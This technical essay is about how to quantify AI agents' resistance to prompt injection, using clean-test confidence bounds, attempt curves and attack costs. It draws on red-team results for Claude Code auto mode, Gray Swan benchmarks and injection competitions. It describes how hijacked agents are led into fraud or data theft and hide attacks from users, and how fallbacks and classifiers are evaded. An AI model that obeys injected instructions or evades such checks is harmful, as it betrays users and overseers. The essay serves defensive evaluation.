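Large banks in the EU face longer tests. Under TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank published in 2018, hired testers attack a bank's live systems, imitating the groups most likely to target it. Most of the bank's security staff don't know about the test. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that the authorities select to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years. Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, the active attack phase must last at least twelve weeks, which gives testers time to move slowly and avoid notice, as a real intruder would.

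When the twelve weeks are over, the attackers and the bank's defenders go through the attack together, the bank plans its repairs, and the authority attests that the test followed the rules, but nobody passes or fails. If the attackers get stuck during the test, the few employees who know about it can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or inside information, so that the remaining time isn't wasted. Organisers of agent tests could likewise give the tool names to a team that has spent a week failing to learn them, provided the rating accounts for the help, as it does for open samples of smartcards.

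Burglary ratings for safes use much shorter times. Under UL 687, the US standard for burglary-resistant safes, a TL-15 safe must resist specified hand and power tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe must resist a slightly wider set for 30 minutes. Higher classes add cutting torches and, at the top, explosives, with times of up to 60 minutes. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe, so rests and tool changes don't count. The safe earns its rating if they haven't opened the door or made a hole of a set size when the time runs out.

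A fifteen-minute test is useful for a safe because an alarm may bring the police in about that time. The burglar also has much the same tools as the tester and has to do the same physical work on every safe. None of this holds for an agent that anyone can practise on privately. A short test would make sense for an agent only if defenders could detect and stop an attack within that time and the attacker couldn't rehearse elsewhere.

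### Effort in place of operating time

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and colleagues, in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether the mathematics of reliability could be applied to security. Reliability engineers describe a machine by its average operating time between failures, or by the probability that it completes a mission of a given length without failing. Operating time is a poor measure of security because a system may run for a year without being attacked and then be breached in an afternoon when someone tries. The paper proposed replacing time with attacker effort. The mean time to failure then becomes the mean effort to the next breach, and the probability of surviving a mission becomes the probability of withstanding a given amount of effort.

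Littlewood and colleagues left open how to measure effort and whether its different kinds could be reduced to one number. But the analogy does let a developer state the requirement for an agent precisely. The developer picks an amount of attacker effort, say 10 person-days, and the largest acceptable chance that attackers find a working attack within it, say 5%. The developer must then work out how much clean testing would support the claim that the agent meets this requirement.

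### From clean days to an upper limit

Call the discovery of a working attack a break, and suppose that testers make breaks at a constant average rate of λ per person-day. Divide a test of D person-days into n short, equal pieces. The chance of a break in any one piece is about λD/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without a break is (1 − λD/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches

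P(no break in D days) = e^(−λD)

A high rate makes a clean result unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λD) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ D ≈ 3 ÷ D

Thirty clean days therefore give an upper limit of about 0.1 breaks a day. At that rate, attackers who spend 10 days on the agent have a 63% chance of breaking it (1 − e^(−1)). That figure is the highest chance the test can't rule out, not an estimate of how likely a break is.

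For any number of attacker-days A, the upper limit on the chance of a break is 1 − 0.05^(A/D). If the attackers work for as long as the testers did, A equals D and the limit is 95%, which is hardly a limit at all. Turning the formula round gives the testing needed to keep the chance at or below some value q:

D = A × ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q)

| Highest acceptable chance of a break | Clean days needed per attacker-day | Clean days needed for 10 attacker-days |
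|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 43 |
| 20% | 13.4 | 134 |
| 10% | 28.4 | 284 |
| 5% | 58.4 | 584 |
| 1% | 298 | 2,981 |

To show that the chance of a successful attack is at most 5% over 10 attacker-days, a single tester would have to try for more than two and a half working years without succeeding. A team of seven would need about four months, and the developer might well have replaced the model by then. By the same formula, a clean CSPN evaluation of the standard 25 days leaves an upper limit of 70% over 10 attacker-days, and one of 60 days leaves 39%. The true limits are higher because laboratories spend some of those days on documents and on checking that the product works as described.

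An upper limit is deliberately pessimistic, and a developer could reasonably ask for a best estimate instead. A best estimate requires an assumption about how plausible each break rate was before the test. If all rates were equally plausible, then by Bayes's rule the chance of a break in the next A days, after D clean days, is A ÷ (A + D). After thirty clean days, the chance of a break in the next ten is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. A developer who starts out more optimistic gets a lower figure, but has to justify the optimism with something other than the test.

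### Two assumptions that can fail

Testers are unlikely to find vulnerabilities at a constant rate throughout a test. *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson, 1997) draws on experiments in which students attacked a university computer system and logged their working time. It divides the intrusion process into a learning phase, a standard phase in which attackers used known methods, and an innovative phase in which they had to invent new ones. Breaches were common only in the standard phase, where the working time between them roughly fit a constant rate.

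Testers may spend most of a short test learning how an unfamiliar agent works. If they spend the first 20 of 30 days this way, with little chance of a break, only the other 10 days count as evidence. The upper limit on the break rate then rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a day, and an attacker who already knows the agent could have up to a 95% chance of a break within 10 days. The rate can also fall once testers have used up the well-known attacks, so the average over the whole test may overstate how quickly someone would find a new one. Testers should therefore report how many days they spent learning the system, trying known attacks and inventing new ones.

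The formula also assumes that the testers are as good as the attackers. If real attackers find breaks three times as fast, 30 clean tester-days are equivalent to only 10 attacker-days, and the upper limit on the chance of a break in a 10-day attack is again 95%. Littlewood's analogy is weakest here, because a pump's failure rate doesn't depend on an attacker's skill. The 10 attacker-days in these examples are the total across all attackers, so a hundred people who each spend about an hour use them up.

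A test also loses much of its value if the developer can decide when to stop. An agent that testers break once every ten days on average has a 37% chance of getting through any given ten days unbroken. A developer who makes a small fix after every break and keeps testing until there have been ten clean days in a row will probably get them before long, even if the fixes do nothing. CSPN prevents this by banning updates, so that all the days apply to one version, and by having the laboratory agree the number of days beforehand.

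### 720 attempts against Claude Code

Many tests of agents count attempts instead of days. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

One prominent clean result, from August 2026, concerns auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Auto mode lets the agent work without asking the user to approve each step, while a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test it with indirect prompt injections. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen beforehand, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm in real use, such as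 fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode.

If all 720 runs are independent, the upper limit on the success rate per attempt is 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same injected text and the same task, so a model that resists the text once will probably resist it again. If only the scenarios are independent, the sample size is 72 and the upper limit is about 4%. That limit applies to the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

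The truth probably lies somewhere between the two. Survey statisticians deal with clustered data of this kind by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, which gives a limit of 2.3%. We can't estimate the correlation when every result is zero, so 4% is the safer figure to quote.

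These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs used a fixed suite of attacks that had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt to the models under test. A stronger attacker can easily exceed these limits. In the swarm experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, the weaker attackers' clean result would have given an upper limit of about 3%, but the strongest attacker reached 13% with the same number of tries.

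The test also shows little about how much auto mode helps. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would all fail about half the time, so an unprotected model could easily have blocked all 720 too. Measuring what auto mode adds would require attacks that often succeed without it.

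The software developer Willison called Anthropic's statements on prompt injection "big claims". Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a targeted attack on Claude Code in auto mode. It succeeded in 60 to 80% of a small sample, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) and other reports. *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that three versions of the attack worked in three, three and four of five runs. Rehberger cautioned that the samples were too small to give a general success rate (Crosley, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*).

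Five runs are still enough to show that the attack's success rate is well above 4%, since three successes in five give a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. Both results can be correct, because the 4% applies to attacks like those in Trajectory Labs' suite, while Rehberger wrote an attack for this particular target. The 60 to 80% figures measure how reliably a finished attack works. They don't show how much effort the agent withstood, because they don't include the time it takes to find an attack, which the rate λ depends on.

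Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without classifying it as a vulnerability, according to Cornelißen. The company replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and was working as designed. It considers the security boundary to be the agent's isolation from the rest of the computer and the controls on its network access. This is consistent with Anthropic's original announcement, in which it warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But the reply also limits what can be concluded from the clean result. If isolation and network controls protect the user, a developer has to set the required attacker effort for the whole installation and test it in the configuration customers run.

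### What a time box is good for

A time-boxed test is good at identifying weak products. If a break takes five days to find on average, a 25-day test will find one more than 99% of the time. If it takes fifty days, the product will pass 61% of the time, and if it takes five hundred, it will pass 95% of the time. A clean result is therefore strong evidence that a product isn't very weak, but it is much less useful for distinguishing a fairly strong product from an excellent one, since both will usually pass.

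Testers can also use the same time-boxed test to compare products, as long as attacks succeed against at least one of them. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attempts (42 of 720) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its automatic review of actions switched on. With ten runs per scenario, those successes must come from at least five scenarios. If the two products were equally vulnerable, the chance that all five would be Codex failures is at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. The difference is probably real for these attacks, even on this cautious count. It may not hold for the products people now use, because OpenAI had released a new version of its review feature by the time Anthropic published the results, and the test left out both companies' browser safeguards.

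Successful attacks are often more useful than a clean result, because the developer can fix the weaknesses they expose. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks planting synthetic attacks in records of coding sessions to see which ones auto mode's classifier would miss. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen. On that set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The retest measured the improvement directly, which two clean results could not have done.

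A clean result from a time-boxed test of ordinary length cannot show that a capable attacker with a few weeks will probably fail. By the formula above, a developer who wanted to show that the attacker's chance of success over 20 attacker-days is below 5% would need nearly 1,200 clean days from testers as good as the attacker. Few developers will pay for that much human testing before a release. They can run automated attackers for far longer, but a machine-day counts as a person-day only if the program finds breaks as quickly as a person would. A developer who can't get enough testing either way has to rely on controls that still work after the model has been hijacked, and test those separately.

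## Counting attempts, queries and compute

Automated attackers can work for far longer than human testers, and their effort is easy to count. Their budget may be set in attempts, queries (single requests to the target model) or compute. They succeed more often as any of these grows, but the increase varies widely between agents.

### Success as a curve

Researchers can plot how the share of scenarios in which an attack has succeeded changes with the number of attempts. The curve never falls, because a later failure doesn't undo an earlier success. If the attacker doesn't improve along the way, the curve starts at the attempt-level success rate and ends at the scenario-level rate, so a developer who publishes both rates gives readers its two endpoints.

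An agent's measured resistance can depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In February 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4.6 working as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts. (These last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in later versions of the test.) A report could fairly describe the unprotected agent as resisting about four attacks out of five or as broken in nearly four scenarios out of five, depending on whether it counted one attempt or 200.

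The simplest model of such a curve assumes, as the rule of three does, that every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p. For k attempts it gives

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 17.8%, the formula predicts a 79% chance of success after eight attempts, but the attacker in the test took up to 200 attempts to get that far. For an older result on Claude Opus 4.5, the formula is close at ten attempts but much too high at a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

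### One weak scenario out of fourteen

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives both rates for coding, computer use and browsing, so readers can check the formula for each. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. In the browsing test, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, and a program in each test environment checked whether the injection had worked.

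The safeguards also differed by setting. In coding and computer use, Anthropic tested the model with and without probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In browsing, it compared the model alone with the model in auto mode, which adds the classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table gives the results with extended reasoning on, next to the number of broken scenarios the formula predicts.

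| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Broken scenarios predicted | Broken scenarios observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, probes on | 200 | 0.18% | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, probes on | 200 | 0.25% | 6 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing, no safeguards | 10 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
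| Browsing, auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The formula predicts too many broken scenarios in every row with any successes. Chance can't explain the gap. If all 14 computer-use scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the probability of breaking at most one would have been below 1 in 100,000.

The successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. In computer use without safeguards, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario where attacks worked 7.5% of the time. All 2,600 attempts at the other 13 scenarios failed. The browsing successes were spread over 11 scenarios, where about 48 of 110 attempts (44%) succeeded.

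A correct formula has to give each scenario its own success rate. If scenario i has rate pᵢ and there are N scenarios, the expected share of broken scenarios after k attempts is

S(k) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Putting the average success rate into the simple formula always gives a result at least as high as applying the formula to each scenario and averaging the results. For example, two scenarios with success rates of 0% and 2% have an average rate of 1%. At that rate, the simple formula predicts that 200 attempts will break 87% of scenarios. The actual average is 49%, because the first scenario never breaks and the second breaks 98% of the time. Extra attempts add nothing when a scenario is already broken or can't be broken.

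Because all 15 computer-use successes fell in one scenario, we can reconstruct the whole curve from the published figures. If a scenario had c successes in n attempts, the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the weak scenario n is 200 and c is 15. Dividing the result by 14 gives the average over all the scenarios.

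| Attempts per scenario | Broken scenarios if all were equally weak | Broken scenarios, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 23.7% | 7.1% |
| 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% |

The curve is flat after about 50 attempts, so the last 150 add almost no information about the weak scenario. They are still useful for the other 13, where all 200 attempts failed. By the rule of three, that limits this attacker's success rate in each of those scenarios to about 1.5%. The reconstruction also assumes that the attacker was no better at its 200th attempt than at its first. The coding curve can't be rebuilt this way, because Anthropic didn't publish how the roughly 45 successes were divided among the 13 broken coding scenarios. Publishing a count for each scenario would let anyone calculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts.

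Clustering also affects how much progress a developer appears to have made. In the coding test, the attempt-level rate fell by a factor of more than twelve, from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 23 to 13. Most of the improvement therefore came from attacks working less often in scenarios that attackers could still break, which helps much less against an attacker with 200 attempts than against one with a single attempt.

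When successes are rare, the success rate and the number of broken scenarios can also move in opposite directions. For another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, the probes cut the success rate of coding attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes probably didn't make the agent weaker. Each run had only about 35 successes, so a few landing in different scenarios is enough to change the count.

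The zero for browsing hides differences between models. Without safeguards, attackers broke 71 of the 129 browsing scenarios for Mythos 5 and 9 for Claude Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, they broke none for either model. The test at ten attempts can't show whether auto mode protects both models equally well, or whether Mythos 5 would start to fail at fifty attempts.

### What counts as an attempt

Two results reported at 200 attempts can involve quite different amounts of preparation. Before the coding test, Gray Swan had optimised the attacker against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The attacker was therefore tuned to those scenarios but not to Opus 5. In the computer-use test, the attacker could optimise directly against the test cases.

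Ten browsing attempts may also be less varied than they sound. Anthropic repeated the test in September, with 110 scenarios, for the system card of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. It explained that red-teamers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and that testers then ran the finished attacks on the newer models. If the July test worked the same way, it measured how reliably Opus 5 withstood ten tries with attacks developed against an older model, not what the red-teamers could have achieved by studying Opus 5.

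Anthropic also chose browsing scenarios in which the agent is sure to encounter the attack. Its earlier browsing test gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and likewise reported success as a share of the attacks the model encountered. This is sensible for measuring the model, since a page the agent never opens can't test it. But if the agent opens a real attacker's page in only one run out of twenty, the attacker needs about twenty times as many runs as in the test.

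Gray Swan also later discovered that the July runs labelled as having extended reasoning off had it on for the newest Claude models. With the setting corrected in September, attacks on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded in 3.57% of attempts with reasoning off and 0.18% with it on. The July figures had been 0.39% and 0.54%, which made the setting look unimportant.

### A better-trained attacker with the same 200 attempts

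The September results show that an attempt count can leave out large differences in attacker strength. Gray Swan had built a stronger version of Shade for coding, trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks. Anthropic ran the old and new versions on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The figures below are for models with extended reasoning on.

| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes on |
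|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%; 27 of 40 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70%; 31 of 40 | 86.87%; 40 of 40 | 34.09%; 39 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%; 7 of 40 | 19.47%; 36 of 40 | 15.76%; 35 of 40 |

Against Opus 5, the newer, stronger attacker succeeded in nine attempts out of ten. The older attacker would have needed an enormous number of attempts to do as well, and in some scenarios might never have done so. Much of the newer attacker's effort went into training, which the test's count of attempts doesn't include. Anthropic considers the set-up far more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, but plans to use it as its main coding benchmark.

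A flat curve therefore shows that one particular attacker has no new kinds of attack to try. By September, attackers had found successful attacks on all 40 coding scenarios, including 27 that had each withstood 200 attempts as of July and that a developer might reasonably have thought secure.

The right-hand columns also show a weakness of the scenario-level rate. For Opus 5, the probes cut successful attempts from 91% to 18%, a large benefit against an attacker with one try. But with 200 attempts, an attacker this strong still broke all 40 scenarios, so the scenario-level rate stayed at its maximum and did not show the improvement. A result at 1 or 10 attempts would have shown it.

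Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but worse against the new, stronger one. A fallback in Anthropic's products partly explains the reversal. When a classifier detects content related to hacking, the product can have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. The September tests were the first to include this fallback, so their figures for Opus 5 aren't directly comparable with those from July.

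Of the requests that got a valid response in the older attacker's test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1 and 57% of those meant for Opus 5. In Fable 5.1's test against the stronger attacker, all the successful attacks also came from responses by Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injected instructions. This is encouraging, but the requests the classifier let through may have been easier to resist than those it diverted.

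The attack success rate for the whole product is what matters to a user. A fallback intended to stop misuse gave these attackers a weaker target, and an attacker who learned this could presumably trigger the fallback deliberately by writing injections that look like hacking requests. Measuring only Fable 5.1's own answers would have missed attacks that succeed through the fallback.

### Scores at 1 and 15 attempts

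Tests against one company's models don't show how agents from different companies compare. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark does this by replaying a fixed set of attacks, drawn from its public competitions, against many models. It gives the probability of at least one success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. In the July version, with 28 scenarios, the scores that Anthropic published included these:

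| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

One attempt at GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was thus more likely to succeed than fifteen at Opus 5. At 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from outside Anthropic. From Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1%, the simple formula predicts 38% at 15 attempts, nearly double the real figure. For Opus 5 it predicts 3.0%, only a percentage point too high, because clustering has little effect when success rates are so low and attempts so few.

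The comparison has some limits. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without special protection against injections, and the others through their public services, which may have had such protection. It also picked attacks that had worked on several models, so an agent with an unusual weakness could still score well.

Scores can change without any change to the agent. By September, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Opus 5's score at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The September runs included the fallback to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found that fallback responses were no less robust on this benchmark, so the newer attacks are the more likely cause of the increase. Fable 5.1 had the best score, at 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% for 15 attempts, and most others were between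 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1 is also weaker in one area than its average suggests. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. For an agent that will fill in forms on a desktop, the 4.1% rate is more relevant than the average.

Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included. Kurakin and colleagues measured success rates at two budgets in their swarm experiments on Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon. Those rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, because the swarm revised its attacks as it went, while Gray Swan replayed old ones.

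### What a budget costs

Converting attempts into money makes them easier to compare with other kinds of effort. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The number of tokens in an attempt depends on the task, so the amounts used here are illustrative.

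Suppose an agent queries the model ten times while working on a task. Each query sends the model 20,000 tokens of instructions, earlier messages and tool results, and gets back 500 tokens. A query costs $0.16 for input and $0.02 for output, or $0.18 in total. An attempt of ten queries therefore costs $1.80, and 200 attempts cost $360. Running all 40 coding scenarios at 200 attempts each would cost $14,400.

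An attacker who has copied the agent's set-up can often spend less by starting each attempt at the moment when the model reads the hostile text and looking only at what the model does next. This takes one query instead of ten, so 200 attempts cost $36 and the set of 40 scenarios costs $1,440. A test that limits attempts instead of queries would treat the two methods as the same.

Running the attacking program also costs money. If a model at the same price reads 5,000 tokens about earlier failures and writes 1,000 tokens for each new attempt, it adds $0.08 per attempt, or $16 for 200. An attacker who runs a suitable downloaded model might pay less. Once the attack is used on a victim's agent, the victim pays for the agent's tokens, and the attacker pays only to deliver the text.

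An attacker can pay to avoid some of the waiting. Anthropic's fast mode costs twice as much and produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly. It mainly helps an attacker who has to see one result before writing the next attempt, because an attacker with a fixed list of texts can run them at the same time.

The same prices give a rough discovery cost, which is the cost of finding an attack that works, not of reusing it. In the weak computer-use scenario, about one attempt in 13 succeeded, so at $1.80 an attempt, a success would cost about $24. An attacker who didn't know which of the 14 scenarios was weak, and chose one at random each time, would need about 187 attempts on average and spend about $336. In this example, knowing where to attack saves about $310. An attacker who had to succeed in one of the other 13 scenarios would have spent $360 on 200 attempts without a success.

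The same calculation gives costs for the attackers that Damianakis and Psounis compared. At the lower price of $0.18 per attempt, the catalogue attacker would spend about $95 on its maximum of 529 attempts on a scenario, and the attacker that kept rewriting a strong text would spend about $108 on its 601 attempts. The third attacker's 78 GPU-hours of advance training would cost $234 at $3 per GPU-hour. That is about what the catalogue attacker would spend on two or three of its hardest scenarios, and the training can be reused on other targets.

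All these sums are small compared with a professional tester's wages or what an attacker might gain from a hijacked payment account. A developer who relies on the price of attempts to deter attackers would need a far lower attack success rate than those in the table, or a way to limit attempts that doesn't depend on price.

### Judging an agent by how slowly success grows

Attackers can easily make more attempts, so developers could judge a defence by how slowly the attack success rate rises with the attacker's budget, rather than by the rate at a single budget. A defence that sometimes fails is still useful if a tenfold increase in budget raises the success rate only slightly. One that holds for 10 attempts but fails by 100 protects only against attackers who give up early.

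Two hypothetical agents, each facing 100 scenarios, show why the choice of budget matters. Attacks on Agent A succeed half the time in 10 of the scenarios and never in the other 90. Attacks on Agent B succeed 1% of the time in every scenario.

| Attempts per scenario | Agent A: scenarios broken | Agent B: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 10.0% | 39.5% |
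| 200 | 10.0% | 86.6% |

With one attempt, B looks five times as safe as A. They are nearly equal at 10 attempts, and B is worse from the 11th. By 200 attempts, an attacker has broken B in almost nine times as many scenarios as A. A developer who tested only up to 10 attempts would release B and might reject A, even though A's problem affects only ten scenarios and so could be much easier to fix.

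Anthropic's July computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.8 showed a milder version of this. With extended reasoning on, a larger share of attempts succeeded (7.14%, against 6.21% with it off), but they broke fewer scenarios (7 of 14, against 9). Turning extended reasoning off therefore looks safer at one attempt but less safe at 200. The difference of two scenarios could easily be chance, so the result supports publishing both figures more than it supports preferring either setting.

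Growth can be measured in percentage points added per tenfold increase in attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, going from 1 attempt to 10 added 28.9 points, and going from 10 to 100 added 29.4, so the curve is almost a straight line when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic scale. That trend can't continue for another two tenfold increases, because it would pass 100%.

Growth alone is a poor measure, because an agent that fails in 60% of scenarios at the first attempt and 61% at the 200th has a nearly flat curve but is useless. A developer could instead fix a success rate, such as 10% of scenarios, and report how many attempts the attacker needs to reach it. The attacker reaches that rate on the first attempt against this agent and after 11 attempts against B, but only approaches it against A. The developer can also use this measure to set a required effort, for example that attackers need at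 least 500 attempts to break 10% of scenarios.

How quickly the success rate rises with more attempts also depends on the attacker. The curve for a fixed set of attacks tends to flatten as the useful ones run out, but an attacker who learns can make it steeper. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attacker had stayed equally good, the swarm's success rate against Gemini 4 Argon would have grown from 13% at 150 tries to about 26% at 320. If some scenarios had been more vulnerable than others, it would have grown less. The actual rate at 320 was 34%, which is what we'd expect if the attackers were improving, although with 100 scenarios the excess might be luck. A developer therefore can't safely extrapolate an adaptive attacker's success rate from a small budget to a large one, and has to run the larger test.

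## Human skill and working time as measures of effort

A count of attempts treats a careless guess and a well-planned attack as equal. Suppose each of an expert's attempts on an agent succeeds 10% of the time and each of a beginner's succeeds 0.05% of the time. The expert has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The beginner needs about a thousand attempts for nearly the same chance (39%). If p₁ is the expert's success rate and p₂ the beginner's, one expert attempt is worth

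ln(1 − p₁) ÷ ln(1 − p₂)

beginner attempts, or about 211 in this case. Attempts by programs aren't equal either. When Damianakis and Psounis included training costs, one attempt by the most expensive of their four attackers used 24 times as much compute as one by the cheapest.

The exchange rate of 211 holds only for one target. A beginner who knows a single trick may do almost as well as the expert against an agent that falls for it. Against an agent trained to resist that trick, the same beginner may have no chance, however many attempts they make. Hours of expert work and the price of a working attack both measure skill more directly than the number of attempts does. To use either measure, a developer needs to know roughly how much skilled people add. Two large experiments have compared skilled people with other attackers.

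### People and programs against twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups published in October 2025, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). Some defences add instructions to the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others retrain the model on known attacks, filter its input, or use a hidden test to detect injected text. The designers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to beat it, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

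Both a search program and people attacked the defences for agents. In the program, one AI model rewrote earlier attempts, another scored how close each had come to succeeding, and the best went into the next round. The program could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The people were more than 500 entrants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges paired a user's task from AgentDojo with an unwanted action, and entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text. Entrants didn't know which defence they faced, if any.

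People and the program both attacked 29 of the scenarios. Together, the people broke all 29, while the program broke 69%. But the contest combined many people's attempts, and the program ran only once per scenario. If each person had a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one of 100 people working independently would break it more than 99% of the time. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two broke fewer than the program. That difference is too small to show that a good human attacker was better than the program, but the large group did find attacks the program missed.

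More queries might not have closed that gap. The program usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so it probably needed new ideas or a fresh start. Information about the target helped it in one case. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. Against one model with this defence, the program succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked and 95% of the time with a description of it. Developers should record such knowledge of the target separately from skill.

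The share of contest entries that succeed is a poor measure of a defence, because it depends on who enters. Entries against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8% of the time with a filter called PromptGuard in place and 9.3% of the time without it. This is probably because the two challenges attracted different people, or because the same people had learned more by the time they tried the second one, not because the filter made the agent easier to attack.

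### 464 people against 13 models

A larger competition, run by Gray Swan with AI developers and government institutes, focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action the agent had to take. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final reply.

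The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. They could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attempts. Counting only the submitted attempts would raise the success rate to 12.8%, with no change in the attackers or the agents.

Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke all 37 scenarios in the main rounds for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 13 for Opus 4.5, in about 12,000 attempts. Scores on a test of scientific knowledge barely predicted which models would resist. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores but very different attack success rates.

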